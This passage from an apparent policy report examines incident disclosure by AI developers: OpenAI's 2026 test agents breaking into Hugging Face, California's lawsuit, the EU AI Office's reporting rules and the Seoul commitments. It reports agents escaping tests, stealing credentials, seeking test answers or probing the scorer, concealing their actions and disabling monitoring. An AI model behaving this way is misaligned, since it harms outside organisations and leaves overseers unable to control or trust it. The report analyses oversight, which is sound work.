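OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to analyse the incident. They published 91 pages on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That week includes the agents' return to the internet and the attack, but not the May observation, the decision of 27 June, the takeover that responders found on 5 July or the discovery of 19 and 20 July.

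Within its limits, the review was useful. Hugging Face had worked from the traces the agents left on its systems, and one of its investigators thought the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported in July. The agents seemed to be looking for answers to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) examined the agents' reasoning and messages and concluded, somewhat differently, that they mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. These differences affect the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little about agents that want to study the scorer.

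But the reviewers' task was to explain the models' behaviour during one week, while the dispute over disclosure is mainly about what OpenAI's staff did in the two months before it. Outsiders depend on OpenAI's word for that. CrowdStrike, a security firm, also checked key findings. OpenAI says it retained the firm, among other experts, to assist its outside lawyers. American companies often hire investigators through lawyers because this can make the investigators' work privileged, in which case the company could withhold it from a regulator or an opponent in court.

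A future review could avoid the gap if the reviewers chose the period themselves, or if the developer had to let them follow evidence into earlier periods. Schuett's proposed internal audit function would also be free to ask why the on-call staff let a test continue. Neither approach would require publishing anything that helps an attacker.

### Why the attack fell below SB 53's threshold

Pho reported on 9 September that the state did not consider the attack reportable under SB 53. The attack does not meet the act's definitions for three of its four classes of critical safety incident.

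The agents took credentials and four private code repositories from Hugging Face, but OpenAI does not report losing any of its own model weights. The damage it describes is far below the act's threshold for catastrophic harm. The attorney general repeatedly calls such events losses of control in the complaint. Under the act, however, they would be reportable as losses of control only if someone was hurt, and no injury is known.

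The class for deception is less clear, because it does not require harm. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports that agents tried to conceal what they had done, according to an independent investigation cited in the complaint. The exception for staged tests would not obviously apply, since OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. The act also requires that the deception raise the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's description of the agents' abilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape" could support a claim that it did.

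On the other hand, concealment aimed at Hugging Face would not count as deceiving the developer. The agents were also trying to steal test material, which is far less serious than killing 50 people. An official could reasonably decide either way. A developer would have to make the same judgement before the state knew about the case, and could choose the interpretation that didn't require a report.

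The state would have learned little from a report on the July attack anyway. It would have been due on 4 August, 15 days after discovery on 20 July and two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly. A report on the May observation would have been far more useful. If that event had been reportable, the same 15-day deadline would have fallen on 10 June, a month before the break-in. Nobody had been harmed by then, so a rule that requires reports only after harm excludes the warning most likely to prevent it.

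The usual objection to a lower threshold is that the state would receive too many trivial reports. This has some force for failed attempts, which may happen constantly in training, but less for agents that actually reach the internet or another organisation's systems, since even a few dozen such reports a year from each company would be manageable. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, considers the narrower law a mistake and thinks the governor should have accepted the original draft.

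### From a public letter to subpoenas

In August, a coalition of attorneys general from other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, without waiting for companies to have a duty to report. According to City & State PA (2026), they complained of the company's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" and said it may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They relied on public information, which at least one office seems to have misread. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes an experimental model that OpenAI "released" in July, but OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that only a few of its staff used and that the company never intended to release.

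The difference has legal consequences, because SB 53's transparency reports do not cover a prototype that never leaves the company.

In August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena covering the July attack and anything connected with other unauthorised access by OpenAI's models that month. The subpoena specifies which day's version of OpenAI's announcement it means, a sensible precaution because the company was still updating the page. But investigators who do not know what happened have to guess which months to ask about, and this subpoena would not cover an unrelated intrusion in May or June.

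California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, already had some influence over OpenAI because he had approved its restructuring in 2025. The approval came with a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", and by early September he had opened a formal investigation.

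News reports date the subpoena differently. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) puts it in September, while IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) puts it in October. The complaint gives 30 September as the date of service, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The October date may reflect when the news came out.

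California sued on 16 November, 47 days after it served the subpoena. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" and refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's description of what it received, including redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". If this is accurate, OpenAI had already sent those messages to other people, and they are unlikely to show who saw what in May or why the June test continued.

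Seven weeks is a short time to answer a broad subpoena, particularly while other states are asking similar questions, and OpenAI could argue that it needed longer to check sensitive records. That would justify delivering the records in stages, but not withholding a basic list of incidents that the company had already counted. Bonta's office has also invited anyone with relevant information to come forward, and KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

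### More than 80 losses of control

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents "over 80 times during testing". Bonta's public statements on the number vary. His press release gives "at least 80", and he has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

OpenAI's public incident log lists 28 events, according to Focal News. If all 28 are among the 80 or more incidents, the company had kept at least 52 from the public. That is about two thirds, less than the "vast majority" that Focal News describes. However, the two lists may count incidents differently. The complaint treats the attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents, as one incident, and the public log might likewise group several related losses of control into a single entry.

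OpenAI reported the 80 cases, but IBTimes UK points out that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have involved an outside victim; in others, an agent may have stayed within OpenAI's own systems. The total is also of little use for estimating how often control fails, because the introduction to the complaint does not give the number of tests or the period they covered. It does not show that OpenAI is more careless than its rivals either, since a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that does not look.

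Even so, the figure shows that OpenAI knew much more than it had published. According to KPBS, the state claims the figure exceeds both what OpenAI had disclosed and what outside researchers had found. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times. By mid-November, the unpublished cases either had failed to meet that low standard or were still waiting for review. OpenAI may have had good reasons to withhold individual cases, such as a victim's request for privacy, but it could have explained the total without naming anyone.

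In statements quoted by Associated Press and CBS News, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri neither disputes nor explains the number. He says the company has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem since July, and cites its technical report, the independent review, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying when agents act against instructions. The Vanguard USA also reports him as saying that OpenAI has notified the affected organisations.

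Pusateri also replies that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. This has some merit, since Johnson notes that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic. A shared technical problem would also be a poor answer to the claim that OpenAI withheld records, since each company decides for itself how to respond to a subpoena.

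No court has tested any of these claims. California makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a party believes are true but may not know first-hand. The Standard's *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter the following Sunday. The suit may produce better evidence, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over internal records and its staff to testify.

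The state also alleges that OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, Headwaters Wire reports. After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS. SB 53 prohibits breaking a published safety framework, so the alleged failure resembles a breach of that act even though the attack itself was not reportable.

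Under the older consumer law, California seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two named defendants. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the fines would total $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled, and the state also seeks other remedies.

### Other companies and who spoke first

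Developers other than OpenAI also lost control of models in 2026. KPBS reports that Anthropic and Meta have each said that their systems hacked into places they should not have. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic announced its incidents on 30 July. They happened during misconfigured tests and date back to April.

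| Company and incident | Date of incident | Date of discovery | Date of disclosure | Who revealed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents online without permission | From 26 May | About 26 May | By 26 August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face revealed the attack, OpenAI its own role |
| OpenAI: agents able to disable monitoring | Before October | By early October | Early October | OpenAI |
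| Anthropic: three organisations breached | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta: unauthorised access | KPBS gives no date | KPBS gives no date | By 16 November | KPBS cites Meta's own statement |
| Google | KPBS names no incident | – | – | – |

Google's row would be empty whether Google had contained its models, failed to notice an escape, or noticed one and not disclosed it, so the empty row is not evidence of a better record. Pusateri's remark about every major developer does not show which of these happened, because a company can identify a risk without having had an accident.

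Most of the disclosures in the table were legally voluntary, since SB 53 did not clearly require them, but few came without outside pressure. By the time OpenAI acknowledged its part in the July attack, Hugging Face had published about the attack and held evidence pointing to OpenAI. OpenAI described the May and June warnings when several states were already asking questions. Reuters, in the Hindustan Times article, found that companies across the industry often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

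Anthropic's case is harder to classify. It announced its own incidents, apparently without being forced to by an outside discovery. But it did so nine days after OpenAI's announcement, when some of the events were more than two months old. OpenAI's disclosure may have led Anthropic to search its own records for the same fault. Kolt and colleagues expect this kind of warning between companies to be one of the benefits of reporting.

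The clearest voluntary disclosure is OpenAI's announcement in early October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The Associated Press describes this as OpenAI's own discovery and mentions no victim who might have revealed it first. A month later, the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Bonta cited both the announcement and the research in his complaint against the company.

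## The European Union's model reports

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their agents' break-ins before telling the public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), enforces the 2024 AI Act, and its AI Office supervises the companies that make general-purpose models. The AI Office should receive the test results themselves, with samples of the model's output, whereas California receives only summaries of developers' findings. However, the office usually shouldn't expect the results until the developer releases the model.

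### A voluntary code under a binding law

Article 55 of the Act gives developers of the most advanced models four duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as evaluating the models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the models secure. A *systemic risk* stems from the capabilities of such models and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) puts the threshold for these duties at 10^25 training operations for a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. California's threshold is ten times higher.

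The Act states these duties in general terms. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns them into ten commitments, many with deadlines. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission endorsed it. Its two shorter chapters cover transparency and copyright.

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, which means less paperwork and more legal certainty. CSET describes this as a presumption of conformity, but the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a company could follow it and still be found to have broken the law.

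The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta declined to sign.

A company that does not sign the Code still has the same duties under the Act and must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, the Commission suggests that the company compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. The Commission also warns that the company may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works. Meta could therefore disclose more than a signatory, but only if the Office asked for it.

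### One model's path to the AI Office

Suppose a signatory starts training a model in October, gives it to its own engineers in January and releases it in July. According to guidelines quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run and expects the developer to assess systemic risk continuously from then on.

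The developer first needs a safety framework that defines tiers of risk, including at least one the model has not reached, and describes the safeguards each tier would require. The framework must also estimate when the developer will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier reached so far. The developer has to approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office then gets an unredacted copy within five business days.

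During the model's development, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance. METR suggests running them each time the effective computing power doubles and before new teams get access. The Code does not require the company to send these results to the Office as they come in.

A developer must complete a full assessment of a model before releasing it. The assessment always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. If the developer judges any of them unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

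The developer puts the results in a *Model Report*. Samwald and colleagues require the report to include every evaluation result relevant to understanding the risk. The invented finding from earlier, in which a model gave dangerous biological help in 3 of 50 tests, would therefore have to appear, along with an explanation of the tasks, the grading and the efforts to draw out the model's full abilities. The developer must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

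If the developer picked five of the 50 transcripts at random, there would be about a 72 percent chance that the sample included none of the three dangerous answers. The Code partly corrects for this by also requiring any transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger random sample. An official who saw three failures in the results and none in the samples would know to ask for the other 45 transcripts.

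The report must also justify the decision to release the model and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. If the developer relied on a filter to catch dangerous answers, for example, the report should say that a reliable way around the filter would change its conclusion. This gives officials something specific to check months later. The developer must also attach any available reports from outside evaluators and describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

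All of this is due by the day of release. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it immediately provides an interim version containing its justification. The Code does not require the developer to wait for the Office to read either document, so European customers could be using the model before any official has read the biology results.

After release, the developer must update the report if something seriously undermines its justification, such as new capabilities, a serious incident or a near miss. If a deliberate change to the model makes the update necessary, the developer must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or the developer will release a more capable one within a month. The developer must send the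 Office each update within five business days of the update's approval.

The public gets much less, because companies publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial or security details. Unlike California's rules for transparency reports, the Code does not require companies to describe what they removed. For the biology tests, the company's published summary might include only that it found some weaknesses and strengthened its filters.

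### Deadlines for serious incidents

Incident reports are due sooner. The deadline depends on the harm the model directly or indirectly led to, and the period starts when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement.

| Type of harm | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
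| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The same deadlines apply if the developer only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. Samwald and colleagues state that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That statement may reassure companies, but it does not protect them from lawsuits over the facts they report.

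OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows how these rules differ from California's. OpenAI confirmed its role on 20 July 2026, so a report to the AI Office on a serious cybersecurity breach would have been due by 25 July, or by 24 July if the evidence OpenAI found on 19 July already gave it reasonable grounds for suspicion. The EU category applies even if no one is hurt, but the attack might not have qualified under SB 53, which would have allowed about ten more days.

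The EU rules would have required less of OpenAI after the warning in May. OpenAI's staff apparently knew of no damage to outsiders at that point. Under the Code, an event that could have become a serious incident but did not is a *near miss*, which has no reporting deadline of its own. A near miss involving a similar model could have obliged OpenAI to update the report on a model it had already released, but only if the event undermined the case for that model's safety. OpenAI would then have had "a reasonable amount of time" to make the update.

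### The Office's powers and its first requests

The obligations for developers began in August 2025, but for a year the AI Office could only engage with companies informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Office's enforcement powers started on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

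The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far above SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

The Office sent its first requests for information in late August, probably on the 24th. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

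One set of requests asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding and says that a company could be fined for ignoring one, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request but may not answer falsely, so the title leaves some doubt about how binding the August letters were. This doubt had little practical effect on the safety requests, since Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says that the companies replied.

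The Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in mid-October. The Commission considered the information the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which cites the Euronews report. On 6 November it sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had taken place in Europe.

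Virkkunen explained the reason to journalists in Lisbon. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. California's attorney general was seeking a similar count from OpenAI that autumn. The EU had a reporting duty that California lacked, but it still did not have the count more than three months after the attack on Hugging Face.

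Virkkunen also said that other companies had had incidents. KPBS did not mention any at Google, but *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed one on 18 September, in which a Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. The November questions that Virkkunen described went only to OpenAI and Anthropic.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

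### A model used only inside the company

Any proceedings would have to settle whether the Act covers models still in testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (The New Indian Express) reports that four members of the European Parliament say this exclusion leaves Europeans unprotected. One of them, Brando Benifei, led Parliament's negotiations on the Act. Constantin (2026) also notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute the Act's reach.

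The Commission answers that the Act applies once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gave Hugging Face as an example but said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing itself. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the escapes show a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument is more useful for prevention, because it concerns what the company should have done before the escapes, but it is harder to reconcile with the exemption. The guidelines that start a model's lifecycle at training support the argument for models that the company eventually releases, but OpenAI says it never intended to release the prototype mainly responsible for the July attack.

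The model from the earlier example, which engineers start using in January, shows what this means for disclosure.

| Situation | What California's disaster agency learns | What the AI Office learns |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of March, only staff have used the model | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, possibly very short | Probably none of its test results, unless the Office asks and the Act applies |
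| The company releases it in July | What the public transparency report contains, plus any further summaries on internal use | Test results, samples, safeguards and how the model has been used, including for building or checking other models |
| The company never releases it | Further summaries if it continues to assess the risk | No Model Report, and perhaps hints in the reports on its other models |
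| It breaks into a European company and injures nobody | Probably no incident report | A report within five days, if the Commission is right about the Act |

The hints in the third row could still be useful. A report on a released model has to outline how more advanced models may differ from it and whether the company will use other AI models to develop it further. An official could infer from this that the company was using a stronger model internally, but would not see that model's test results.

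The EU's approach is better for released models because officials can check the developer's conclusion against the evidence. For internal models, though, California may get information months before the AI Office does, or when the AI Office gets none. A one-page summary in March could be more useful than a complete report in July if the danger came from what the model could do inside the company. The EU could close most of this gap by requiring the first Model Report when staff start using a model for real work. Signatories already promise to proceed with a model's development or use only if they consider its risks acceptable, so some of the analysis should exist by then.

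### Trade secrets, leaks and the Office's staff

Besides safety results, a Model Report must cover material changes in the overall risk landscape. The Code's examples include a new architecture that makes training much more efficient and patterns that suggest new ways of improving models. Developers have good reason to worry about disclosing this information, because a rival would value it far more than a list of failed biology tests.

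The Code limits the exposure by letting developers keep most of the technical descriptions high-level and submit the detailed account of the model's architecture only if the Office requests it. The confidentiality rule in Article 78 of the Act covers whatever the Office receives. These protections seem adequate for test results, which officials cannot judge without the details. They are less convincing for research advances, where a short warning that capabilities may soon jump would serve much of the same purpose as the details.

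Hackers could still steal the reports despite the confidentiality rules. The Code requires developers to protect their models against threats that include a team of about ten experienced attackers with a budget of up to €1 million, but it sets no equivalent standard for the Office's systems. It says only that companies can submit reports through a "sufficiently secure" channel that the Office specifies. When a journalist asked in May 2026 how the Commission would protect its access to advanced models, its spokesman Thomas Regnier gave no specifics, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Office could answer much of this objection by publishing the security standard it meets and letting outside specialists test its systems.

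American law could also limit what the Office sees, because the Code allows redactions in a Model Report only where national security laws require them, and most leading developers are American. The New Indian Express reports that US export control orders delayed European tests of Anthropic's Mythos by months and that an EU official thought this could happen again. Fines would not help much in cases where a developer's own government forbids it to comply.

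The AI Office, which reads the reports, has around 125 staff, who also deal with matters such as copyright and training data. Benifei considers this far too few, and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says the Office needs more technical expertise. The European Commission says it has sought contractors for work that includes evaluating AI agents. It can also consult a scientific panel, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it is building secure facilities to test advanced models itself.

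A small office can still make good use of long reports by reading them selectively. Officials could start with the conditions that a developer said would invalidate its safety case, check whether any had occurred, and request more transcripts where the results looked odd. But this requires staff who can recognise an odd result, and Pandit finds that expertise lacking. More staff would not have solved the problem Virkkunen described in November, because the Office had never received reports of some of the incidents she wanted to know about.

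## International promises to share safety information

In May 2024, more than a year before the EU's duties began, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising governments that they would be open about how they manage severe risks. Four more companies joined later. The signatories include developers in China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as well as the largest American ones, so the pledge covers companies that California and the EU may never regulate. But it is voluntary, and nobody is responsible for collecting and checking what the companies disclose.

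### The wording of the Seoul commitments

The Seoul meeting was the second in a series. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* credits the first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, with agreements to create AI safety institutes and to test AI products before public release. In Seoul, the companies each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Outsiders could check this promise more easily than the earlier agreements.

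*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) covers disclosure in the seventh of its eight clauses. Companies promise "public transparency" about how they carry out the other commitments. They may withhold anything that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the withheld details with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".

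A company's home government is the government of the country where it is headquartered, so OpenAI would report to the United States and Mistral to France. Britain organised the pledge with South Korea but gained little from this clause. DeepMind is based in London, but the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists it and its American parent company, Google, as a single signatory.

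Suppose the developer from the earlier example, whose model gave dangerous biological help in 3 of 50 tests, had signed the commitments. It could reasonably decide that publishing the transcripts would increase risk. The clause would then call for a private report to its home government, but only "as appropriate", so the developer could conclude that this is inappropriate too, tell nobody about the three failures and still claim to have kept its promise. The commitments also specify no deadline, receiving office or minimum content for such a report.

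The commitments use "as appropriate" four times, including to qualify whether companies assess risks before and during training, whether they consider the results of outside evaluations, and whether home governments help set risk thresholds. The eighth clause asks companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks, so a company could comply by saying that none do. The companies agreed only "to work toward information sharing" with one another. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher quoted in the UK government's announcement, wanted lessons from risk assessment to be shared widely so that companies and countries would not repeat each other's mistakes.

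Some of this looseness was probably needed to reach agreement. Companies from rival countries would have been unlikely to accept a fixed deadline for sending test results to a named office, especially when testing methods were still immature. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* pointed out at the time that the exceptions limited the promise of public transparency. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who welcomed the pledge, said governments would have to supplement it with regulation.

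### Who published a framework

MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the pledge on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline. This brought the number of signatories to 20. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included 11 published frameworks in March 2025. By December, its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed 12.

| Result | Number | Signatories |
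|---|---|---|
| Framework published by March 2025 | 11 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) |
| Framework published later | 1 | Nvidia |
| A different kind of document | 2 | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework on METR's list | 6 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

At least seven companies, counting Nvidia, therefore missed the deadline. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR counts neither among the frameworks for severe risks.

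The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, still found no published framework from Mistral or from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Both companies were almost 16 months late by that date. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give the full text only to the AI Office. An unpublished framework would satisfy the Code but not the promise made in Seoul.

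All the leading American developers published some kind of framework, which is a fair result for a pledge without penalties. But a framework contains a company's plans, not the findings of an internal safety audit. A reader can learn from it which capabilities would lead the company to add safeguards, but not whether its latest model has those capabilities. Outsiders can count the published frameworks, but it is harder to show whether the companies also kept their promise to share confidential details.

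### How much the frameworks commit companies to

SB 53 now holds large developers to their own frameworks, so it matters how much they promise in them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this for all 12 published frameworks.

The study scored each of 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and gave quotations and reasons for all 780 judgements. The criteria are adapted from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and governs the whole process. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

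Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion. It was 54 percent, three times the median. This comparison is more useful than the raw scores because at least one AI company has already promised each practice, so others can't dismiss it as impossible. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20 percent and the ceiling was 75 percent. Companies can copy governance practices from older industries, but they still have to invent some methods for analysing risk.

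The frameworks share the Seoul text's main weakness. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. METR reports that all 12 frameworks provide for accountability in some way. But Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 a score of zero for the role of internal audit, and their median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

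SB 53's penalties give companies a reason to keep their promises vague, since a company that promises a specific test by a specific date takes on more legal risk than one that promises to consider testing where appropriate. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting minimum contents for safety frameworks, as the EU's Code does.

The scores measure written commitments, which may be weaker or stronger than a company's actual practice, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. All six researchers did the study at SaferAI, a non-profit, and the criteria come from earlier work led by one of them, Siméon Campos. Someone who thinks nuclear power is a poor model for software would choose different criteria, but could still check the quotations and would find the same discretionary phrases.

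Companies can also change what they promised. In Seoul they committed, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases because competitors might not pause. The Seoul text allows approaches to "evolve" if companies explain the change publicly. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has sensibly revised its commitment or backed away from it.

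### The Future of Life Institute's grades for disclosure

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, grades companies on what they disclose and what they plan. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine developers and 37 indicators. Seven outside experts reviewed public documents and survey answers from five of the companies, then gave grades from A+ to F. The table combines two of the six sets of grades with the record on the Seoul pledge.

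| Company | Signed the Seoul pledge | Published a framework | Information sharing | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | B− | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | B− | C+ |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | D− |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | D− | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | D− | F |

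Signing seems to have made little difference by itself. Z.ai and Mistral signed, but they have the same two grades as Alibaba and DeepSeek, respectively, which did not.

The grade for information sharing is a poor guide to whether a company reports what its audits find. Only one of its ten indicators concerns reporting serious incidents and notifying governments. Others cover the instructions a company gives its chatbot, its position on legislation, whether it answered the Institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company could therefore earn a good grade by being open about how its products should behave while keeping its test failures secret.

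The risk assessment grades are more relevant here because they cover the tests companies have run and how outsiders checked them. No company scored above C+, and the reviewers found that almost none had obtained an independent review of its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, saying that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI deserves some credit for this answer, because the other companies may also use models internally before outside testing is complete without admitting it.

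The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and has to assume that companies' official reports are true. It therefore struggles to tell poor testing from poor disclosure. An F for risk assessment may mean that a company ran no serious tests, or that it ran them and published nothing.

### The count of Chinese model releases

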